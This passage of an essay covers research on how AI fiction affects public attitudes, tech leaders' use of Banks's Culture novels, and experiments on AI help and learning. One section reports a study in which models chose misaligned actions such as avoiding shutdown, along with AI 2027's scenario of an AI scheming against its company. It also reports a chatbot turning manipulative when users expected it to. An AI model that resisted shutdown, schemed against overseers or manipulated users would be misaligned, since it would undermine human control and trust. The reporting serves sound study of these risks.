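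The first group is much more cheerful, which suggests that believing in screen AI doesn't simply mean believing in Skynet. More people found *Black Mirror* realistic than any other title, followed by *Her* at 54 percent. Only 35 percent said the same of the *Terminator* films. Perhaps people who are already keen on AI find its fictional versions easier to believe.

In a 2018 survey of 1,000 Americans, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who described the research on the website Good Authority, asked people which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of the weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference. Half the sample answered the film questions first.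 This reminder had no significant effect overall, but it strengthened opposition among the most devoted fans.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A person can support medical AI and oppose a drone that chooses whom to kill, and the genre contains both Skynet and the helpful android Data from *Star Trek*. The questions about viewing also differed, since Brewer and colleagues asked about science fiction in general, while Carpenter and Young's list included several stories about killer robots. A few Budapest students had become more positive about AI because they found the films unfairly negative. If stories make some people more positive about AI and others more negative, an average over all viewers may show no effect.

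None of these comparisons can prove that watching causes the opinion, because people choose what they watch. Someone who loves gadgets may watch science fiction and support AI for the same reason, and someone who distrusts the army may seek out films in which its machines go out of control. Brewer and colleagues reduced the problem by interviewing people twice and accounting for their earlier opinions, which makes it less likely that the opinion came first. A third factor, such as a growing interest in technology, could still affect both. Carpenter and Young randomized the order of their questions, so their result for devoted fans is better evidence that thinking about the films affects opinions, but it applies to only a small part of the sample.

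### Giving people the story

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment inside the same March 2020 survey (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). Each of the 1,936 participants read a definition of AI. Most also read a sentence about how AI could improve lives, one about how it could end humanity, or both. Most saw a pair of pictures, which showed familiar voice assistants, friendly household robots, or the villains Skynet and Ultron.

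The pictures alone had no significant effect. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. This difference was small, and neither score differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who read neither sentence. Pictures and text had a small combined effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening one appeared with pictures of Skynet and Ultron. Obozintsev's University of Delaware thesis also found that hopeful and frightening descriptions of AI made little difference to opinion.

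The experiment showed people a logo and a photograph, which are a poor substitute for a film. Most American adults had also had decades to hear about the Terminator, so they learned little from the picture, and most of the participants who weren't shown it already knew about him too. The result shows that one more brief reminder of Skynet has almost no effect, but it can't measure the effect that decades of such films may already have had.

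Watching a whole film is a fairer test. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him, or a robot-free film about a time machine. Afterwards, the students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what a care robot might do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large about two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot at either time.

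Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect path, in which the film gave people a clearer idea of what care robots are for, people with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted their own values, and those people were more willing to use one. The first step is the firmest result because only it rests on random assignment. The others are correlations, and somebody who already liked robots could easily score high on all three measures. The experiment did not show that the film itself made people more willing to use a robot, but with so few students it could have missed a moderate effect.

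In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) had 75 people at an Austrian technology museum meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot the size of a puppet. Beforehand, the participants read a short story with Telenoid as the main character, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. The comparison with the leaflet shows that information alone did not have the same effect. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), the person operating the robot did not know who had read what. The operator supplied Telenoid's voice and gestures, so visitors were reacting to its strange body rather than to a machine that thinks.

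Both experiments are evidence against the simple idea that science fiction makes people afraid of machines. But they used only one film and one story, neither about a robot uprising. Darker stories might have different effects, and may change attitudes that researchers aren't measuring. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), which covers three experiments on dystopian fiction unrelated to AI, reports that the stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. A similar study of AI stories could measure whether readers think it is right to sabotage a data centre, as well as whether they like AI.

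### The stories these studies leave out

All the experiments on AI and robots took place before ChatGPT, and they tested reactions to robots, weapons or AI in general. Researchers have barely tested the effects of stories in which people stop thinking for themselves or live in plenty. Nader and colleagues included *WALL-E* in their list of films, but their list of things AI might do had no item about people losing skills. The closest test used *Robot and Frank*, in which an old man relies on a robot for help, but the researchers asked whether people would use the robot, not whether they might become unable to manage without it.

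Polls give one indirect reason to doubt that films are the main source of the fear of dependency. A Budapest student reckoned that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control, yet more Americans in Anthropic's survey worried about cognitive dependency than about AI "going rogue". Films may still make the fear of rogue machines more common. But the fear of dependency has become widespread even though it rarely features in popular films, possibly because people notice signs of dependency in themselves or their children.

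Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting to help people imagine better futures. In backcasting, a group agrees on a future it would like and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They cite an exercise in which AI experts arrived at "entangled AI", meaning AI closely connected with well-being, nature and justice. Their summary describes the values behind that future more than what it would be like to live in it.

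Researchers could test more directly whether a shortage of hopeful stories explains the imagination gap. They could give some people one of Banks's Culture stories and others an unrelated story of the same length, then ask everyone a few weeks later to describe a good future with AI. If people lack only the templates, the Culture readers should describe more than robot vacuum cleaners and do more than repeat Banks. If they did no better than the others, the shortage of hopeful stories would be a poor explanation for the gap.

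## How builders, investors and AI models take up the stories

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and Tesla, recommends Iain M. Banks to people who want to know what the future will be like. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he called Banks's Culture novels the best vision of an AI future he had read. The magazine's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, said she did not find that future very appealing, because humans have so little agency compared with the Minds. Musk insisted that humans do have agency. When she pointed out that Banks was a socialist, he said he did not entirely agree, although Banks had used the word in his own guide to the Culture.

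Musk predicted that by 2036 robots and AI will supply more than anyone could consume. He said money will not matter and work will be optional, like growing vegetables you could buy at a shop. He also thinks humans will probably no longer be in control by then. When Beddoes reminded him that he had once feared people would be pet Labradors at best, he answered, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures." Samuel Butler made a similar joke about tame humans in 1863.

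Musk takes superior minds, plenty and optional work from Banks, but leaves out the shared ownership. Beddoes asked whether he would sell his robots or what they make. He replied that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI far smarter than himself, which doesn't settle who owns the robots before AI reaches that point. For people who lose their jobs, he proposed that the Treasury send cheques. He expects output to grow faster than the money supply, so that prices fall. But a government could reduce the cheques, so people living on them would be in a weaker position than the Australians in *Manna*, who own shares in the factories that supply them.

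Musk said he took SpaceX public partly so that ordinary people could own a piece of it. But he holds more than 80 percent of the voting shares, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, so they can't outvote him. He told The Economist that taxes would eventually leave him with about a quarter of his wealth, and that his wealth only gives him control over the direction of his companies for a time.

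He did not mention the right to leave either. He wants settlements on the moon and Mars, but the settlers would presumably depend on his company's rockets, so they could not simply move away as the Culture's ships can.

*The billionaire who did away with money* (Bellofiore and Vertova, 2026) complains that Musk "takes the Minds and leaves the Culture". The piece is a polemic by two left-wing economists, but its main argument doesn't depend on their politics. The world can already grow enough food for everyone, yet people still starve, so being able to produce plenty does not guarantee that everyone gets some.

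These statements show how Musk explains his forecast, but not where he got it. Fortune (2026) quotes another remark in which he moved straight from the novels, where "money doesn't exist", to his guess that money will stop being relevant. He has mostly used the books for names. His family office, Excession, is named after one of the novels, according to *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026). He also has a commercial reason to build robots. Fortune (2026) reports that he wants them to provide 80 percent of Tesla's value, and that their production has been delayed several times.

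In 2023, Musk signed a call to slow AI down. He now says he sees no way to stop it, and that perhaps people shouldn't stop it even if they could, because the most likely result is abundance for everyone. The managers in *R.U.R.* had much the same reasons for continuing to make robots.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, accepted Musk's forecast "only if the politics permits this great abundance". *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects this with a 2024 essay in which Khosla warned that a small elite could thrive while others faced economic instability. Khosla favours a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Under this plan, the owners of the machines would still keep them, and everyone else's share would depend on voters and governments.

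### Amodei, Altman and the researchers

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in 2024. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* traces the title to a poem by Richard Brautigan, which imagines people free from work and back among the animals while machines watch over them. The essay is more practical than the poem. It covers five subjects, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024): physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

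Amodei ends his essay with Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), he calls the Culture's values "a winning strategy" because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". He keeps the novel's fairness and cooperation but leaves out the blackmail and deception that brought its protagonist, Gurgeh, into the game. According to the commentary *Machina Deus*, the essay's title and ending show a longing to submit to gods. That seems unfair to the ending, which praises the Culture's ethics, not its rulers.

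Amodei opposes forcing AI's benefits on people who want to opt out, but he treats opting out mainly as a problem, because those who refuse could fall further and further behind. Banks, by contrast, counts the freedom to leave as one of the Culture's strengths.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the dangers of AI, uses the same definition of "powerful AI" as his hopeful essay, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. As in Cave and Dihal's pairs, the hope and the fear are about the same machine.

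Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, borrowed Vernor Vinge's term "singularity" for his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" and made it much less frightening. Altman writes that the takeoff has already begun, that intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s, and that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expects them to find new things to do, as they did after earlier technologies. Once researchers have solved alignment, he writes, superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Wide access would not make users owners, though, and a customer can use a service every day without any say in how the company runs it.

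Other technology leaders also like Banks's work. Boucher and McAvan quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has named Banks a personal favourite, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* for his book club. The evidence for Altman is weaker, since Boucher and McAvan list him among Banks's declared readers but cite only commentators who compare OpenAI's plans with the Culture.

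They argue more broadly that the novels give these men a ready-made justification for causing disruption now for the sake of a good future, as the Culture's covert agents do wrong in order to do good. They also warn against concluding that the fiction determines what the men do. That caution is right, and it applies to their own argument too, since a billionaire can admire the Culture's starships without taking its covert agents as a model.

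Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 less famous builders, all AI researchers in the UK, for *What AI researchers read*. Literature played a part in their research topics, career choices and community, and in how they explained their work, thought about ethics and imagined future societies. In *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, Dillon (2022) describes one researcher who wanted to work on robots because of Asimov's stories. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it had not given them their ideas. One major research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, which a researcher there took as a sign that she ought to read them.

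This was a pilot study, and people's memories of what inspired them are unreliable. Dillon says that direct influence on inventions is very rare and that many well-known examples turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story. The interviews better support the claim that fiction gives researchers a shared vocabulary. People who have not read the same authors, most of them white and Anglo-American, may feel left out.

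### Forecasts written as stories

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. An invented company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its AI research, so each generation helps build the next, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. China steals one of the models, and the race with China leaves little time for safety. The company then finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. In one ending, the company continues anyway, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds systems that people can check, and AI brings abundance, but a small committee is in charge.

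The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in a *New York Times* interview the next month that he had read *AI 2027*. This shows that the story reached the government, but not that it changed any policy. By November 2025, Kokotajlo had pushed his own estimate for AGI to around 2030. The later date doesn't refute the mechanism the story describes, but it matters to anyone who treated the title as a deadline.

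In February 2026 the investment newsletter Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario written as if in June 2028. In it, AI works as well as its investors hoped. Companies replace office workers, the workers spend less, and firms with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI. Output looks healthy, but households can't afford to buy it, and then loans start to go bad. The scenario presents investors with the question Alquist asks in *R.U.R.* about who the goods are for.

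Shares in several software and payments companies fell on the next trading day. New American tariffs were also worrying investors, so nobody can say how much of the fall the story caused. The story was published as a scenario, not a prediction. If investors sold because of it, they may have reacted less to new facts than to a clear account of how familiar facts could fit together.

### Is general AI itself a fiction?

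Some critics think the builders' forecasts are a kind of fiction too. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes AGI as a "sociotechnical fiction" that people don't recognise as fiction because it comes from scientists and engineers. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but what he calls deep hype can go on attracting money because its promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date is almost impossible to test. He argues that this suits venture capitalists and helps companies present regulation as obsolete.

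Rehak (2025) went further in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, arguing that no working AGI existed and that no reliable evidence showed current computers could produce one. He attributed continued talk of AGI partly to business motives and partly to fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and Samantha in *Her*. In his view, language models recombine the words they were trained on without understanding them, and every existing AI system is useful only within a narrow field.

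Later results count against that last claim. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, an ability in Amodei's definition, and the same general-purpose models also write software. Rehak's definition of AGI included consciousness and emotions, which a proof can't establish, but a machine doesn't need either one to take over a research job. Musk's forecast also has a date, 2036, so it can be tested, unlike the kind that Belsunces Gonçalves describes.

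The critics' point about who benefits doesn't depend on the technology failing, because an accurate forecast can still raise the share price of its author's company. Bellofiore and Vertova add that when a man with Musk's resources makes a prediction, he is partly announcing what he intends to do. The useful response is to judge the capabilities by tests and to ask which choices each forecast presents as inevitable.

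### What models learn from stories

Language models also learn from the stories. They are trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, which includes novels, film summaries and papers about how AI might deceive people. When someone then tells a model that it is an AI assistant, it may act like the AIs in that text. If most of those AIs scheme, the model could learn to scheme too, so text written to warn about scheming AI could help cause it.

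Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small model that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including mentions of villains such as HAL. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents were written as research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

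The team then gave each model thousands of situations and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. They based one question on a passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not the situations in questions drawn from textbooks.

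| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents had not covered. The bad examples added only six percentage points, and nothing on the textbook questions. Guessing at random would give 50 percent, so the ordinary model showed little preference either way.

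Companies normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Even the model trained earlier on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model's earlier training data described it clearly.

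The experiment is good evidence that the text about AI in a model's training data affects which action it picks on a test. It can't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because the researchers added and removed stories along with everything else written about AI. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. The test involved choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools.

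Users' expectations may matter too. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they expected. The article also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, runs competitions for hopeful stories about AI. In one entry, a central AI distributes goods fairly. The institute wanted to give people something other than the Terminator to imagine. Such stories could also become training text, and Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI in some of their experiments.

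Nobody would need to censor the gloomy classics for this purpose. The model did about as well when the team only added good examples as when it also removed the ordinary discussion of AI. The good examples still contain some danger, since many describe an AI that considers a harmful action, understands why it is tempting and decides against it.

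## Experiments on what AI help does to thinking

In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", nobody can do arithmetic because computers have done it for so long. Researchers can test for a smaller loss of this kind by giving an AI to a randomly chosen group, taking it away, and comparing the group with people who never had it.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

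The researchers changed only the practice period. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to offer hints without revealing the answer. The scores below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. For each chatbot group, the score is the average of the group without AI plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

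| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Books, notes and GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Books, notes and GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, or 48 percent, from a baseline of 28.4, and GPT Tutor raised them by 36 points, or 127 percent. Pupils had the chatbot's help during practice, so only the exam measured what they had learned. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 5.4 points, or 17 percent, lower than the group without AI. The difference between the GPT Tutor group and the group without AI was too small to distinguish from zero. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm but did not make pupils better at working alone.

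The 17 percent gap is 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. That is small enough that many pupils who used GPT Base still did better than many who did not.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that the GPT Base group fell behind mainly because pupils used the chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes might also have misled them, since it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time when the researchers sent it the same message. But the group did not fall significantly further behind on exam questions where the chatbot tended to get the logic of the matching practice problem wrong. If using the chatbot as a crutch was the main cause, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem and could make copying more tempting.

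Pupils also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. This is a reason to be cautious about Pew's finding that chatbot users see more benefit than harm to their own creativity.

The study's main weakness is that the exam came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the GPT Base group was still behind a week later. Another weakness is that all the pupils attended the same school.

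### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic and through its fellowship programme, tested 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

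The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill companies still need when they let AI write their code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught people how Trio works.

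Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and found six habits of use.

| Habit | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the coding over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
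| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who learned most used AI to understand the code. People who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it. But the participants chose these habits themselves, and two people are far too few to establish that the last habit is best. Programmers who ask about concepts may be more curious, and might have done well without AI. The result for the whole AI group is more reliable because the study assigned people to it at random.

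The programmers also had little reason to learn Trio. They received a flat fee, and the instructions told them to finish as fast as possible. A person who needs a library for a new job would probably study it more carefully. In pilot tests, 35 percent of the people in one group that wasn't supposed to use AI used it anyway. When the researchers gave stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. They then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

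An older experiment with beginners had a more encouraging result. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that learners who had trained with an AI code generator later did about as well without it as learners who had trained without one. A week later they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. During training they also had to modify code by hand, which may have made them study what the AI had produced.

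### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, with 1,222 Americans in total, on whether people also stop trying once they lose access to an AI. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. Wrong answers weren't penalized, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as giving up.

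The second experiment repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows what people did after the AI was gone.

| Experiment | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
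| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it. People who were bad at fractions could get the right answers from GPT-5 and stay in the study. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test they took beforehand, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to six. The gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant, although both gaps reappeared in the small reading experiment. The evidence that people did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner.

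In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints or clarification. These groups may have differed in ways other than how they used the AI, so the gap doesn't show that asking for hints protects people. The few who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the group that never had it. Neither had any help, so they must have differed in some other way. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

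They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. Simpler explanations are that the people without AI had had more practice, and that losing a useful tool halfway through is annoying. Participants also earned the same whether or not they got the answers right, so they had less reason to persist with the arithmetic than someone filling in their own tax return would.

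### Brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study in this field, but it has some of the weakest evidence. Its 54 participants each wrote three essays while wearing a cap of electrodes. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, their connectivity rose but stayed below that of people who had worked without tools from the start.

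Unsurprisingly, people remember less of an essay they did not fully write, but the brain recordings are harder to interpret. Kosmyna told *Nature*, whose report Scientific American reprinted, that more connectivity could mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. In the fourth session, people also returned to a topic they had already written about, which may have taken less effort. And people who switched from no tools to ChatGPT showed increased connectivity, the opposite of what we would expect if ChatGPT simply made brains less active.

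In a comment on the study by Kosmyna's team, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study would have needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They add that the team ran up to a thousand statistical tests without explaining clearly how they allowed for chance findings, which become likely with so many tests. Kosmyna's paper also gives opposite accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session. The people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those with no tools, which counts against the idea that every increase in outside help harms thinking.

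Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes how the coverage soon turned into headlines about ChatGPT making people dumber. In *TIME*, Andrew Chow reported that ChatGPT users got lazier with each essay and often copied and pasted by the end. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to write "dumb", "brain rot" or "brain damage". The paper's subtitle, "Accumulation of Cognitive Debt", probably encouraged such headlines.

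### Accepting wrong answers

People can also rely too much on an AI they still have. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

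In the first of three studies, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 could consult a chatbot if they wished. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, in an equally confident tone. People working alone got 46 percent of the puzzles right. People who had the chatbot got 71 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent right when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

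The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people are inclined to give the same wrong answer without it. The drop from 46 to 31.5 percent is a fairer measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. The effect was probably about twice as large on the puzzles where they did.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone. That is worrying, since the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Yet they got about 51 percent correct across its right and wrong answers combined, slightly more than people working alone. Following a much more reliable AI would usually be sensible, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The danger is that someone who has stopped checking cannot tell when the AI is wrong. Because this chatbot was wrong so often,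 the experiment is weak evidence of how often people would catch a rare error.

The later studies added a 30-second limit for some participants and, in the last study, payment and feedback on each answer. People still followed the AI's wrong answers with either change. This was more likely among those who trusted AI more and less likely among those who scored higher on a short intelligence test. These people did not use their ability to solve the puzzles, but the studies don't show that they had lost it. That is closer to *WALL-E* before the captain stands up than to Asimov's story, where people have forgotten how to do arithmetic.

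### When AI improves learning

In an undergraduate physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes, in which students solve problems instead of just listening. In this crossover trial, students used both methods in random order. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students made larger gains in less time with the tutor and were more engaged and motivated. Active learning is much harder to beat than an ordinary lecture. But Kestin and colleagues measured the gains immediately, so the trial doesn't show whether they last. Students with a tutor can also work at their own pace, and some of the gains may come from that rather than from the AI.

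This is consistent with the Turkish result. Kestin's team designed their tutor to teach and compared it with a class. The Turkish pupils had already had the lesson, and many used GPT Base to avoid the practice that was supposed to follow.

Other trials also favour carefully designed help:

- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested Google's LearnLM in UK classrooms, with human tutors checking its messages before pupils saw them. Pupils corrected their mistakes as well as pupils with human tutors alone, and did better on the topics that followed. The human tutors may have picked up ideas from LearnLM and used them in their other sessions, which would hide part of any difference. The trial also can't show how LearnLM would do unsupervised.
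- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to maths hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly from each other.
- *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) replaced ordinary English homework with GPT-4 sessions for some pupils, who then made greater progress in grammar. The trial covered only four classes, so something peculiar to one of them could have affected the result.

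Ordinary chatbots sometimes help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those allowed to use AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, and they enjoyed learning more. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students presumably chose how to use it, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers.

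The results may differ from those of the Turkish experiment because the AI took over a different part of the work. The Turkish exam tested pupils on the kind of problem that GPT Base had solved for them. Contractor and Reyes tested students on a topic, and AI saved the students writing time that they could spend on that topic. A test of essay writing might have had a different result.

How people use AI outside experiments therefore matters a great deal. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of science and engineering students in which 54 percent said they used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent said they used it as a shortcut to answers. Students may not describe themselves accurately, but if the real split is close to this, a single average for all of them would hide a lot of variation.

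Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have this problem on a larger scale. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pools university studies and accounts for the possibility that one study contributes several results. It found no statistically significant differences by subject, length of study, type of task or version of the AI model. These factors may matter little, or the studies may have been too few and too varied to reveal a difference. Pooling also can't correct a poor measure. A meta-analysis would record GPT Base as a success if it used the Turkish practice scores, but as harmful if it used the exam scores. A high average effect therefore means little unless we know whether students still had the AI when they took the test.

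### More alike

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested whether AI reduces the variety of people's ideas. They had people write very short stories, some with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Liu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that AI can reduce human agency in creative work.

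Writing becomes less varied when many people ask one model for ideas on the same subject, because its suggestions resemble each other. Each writer still benefits from accepting one, so nobody has a reason to stop, and readers get less variety. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect for everyday writing, since its writers had set topics and a single source of AI ideas, while people at home choose their own subjects and can ask a model for something more unusual.

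AI-generated images can have a similar effect. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a study in which inexperienced designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than people who used an image search or no aid. The Midjourney users often copied details from the AI's images. Kosmyna's essays are weaker evidence that AI reduces variety, because they resembled one another within every group, including the group that had no tools.

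Forster's lecturers, who compile their lectures from older ones, are an extreme case of the same loss. The experiments don't show whether people keep producing similar work after they stop using AI. The similarity should disappear if it comes only from the AI's suggestions.

### From one lesson to a lifetime

Most of these experiments were very short.

| Study | Time with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
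| Bastani and colleagues | Four practice periods in one term | Later in the same session |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Liu and colleagues | Part of a session of about 15 minutes | Straight afterwards |
| Contractor and Reyes | One timed assignment | Straight afterwards and a week later |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Three essays | In a fourth session, within four months of the start |

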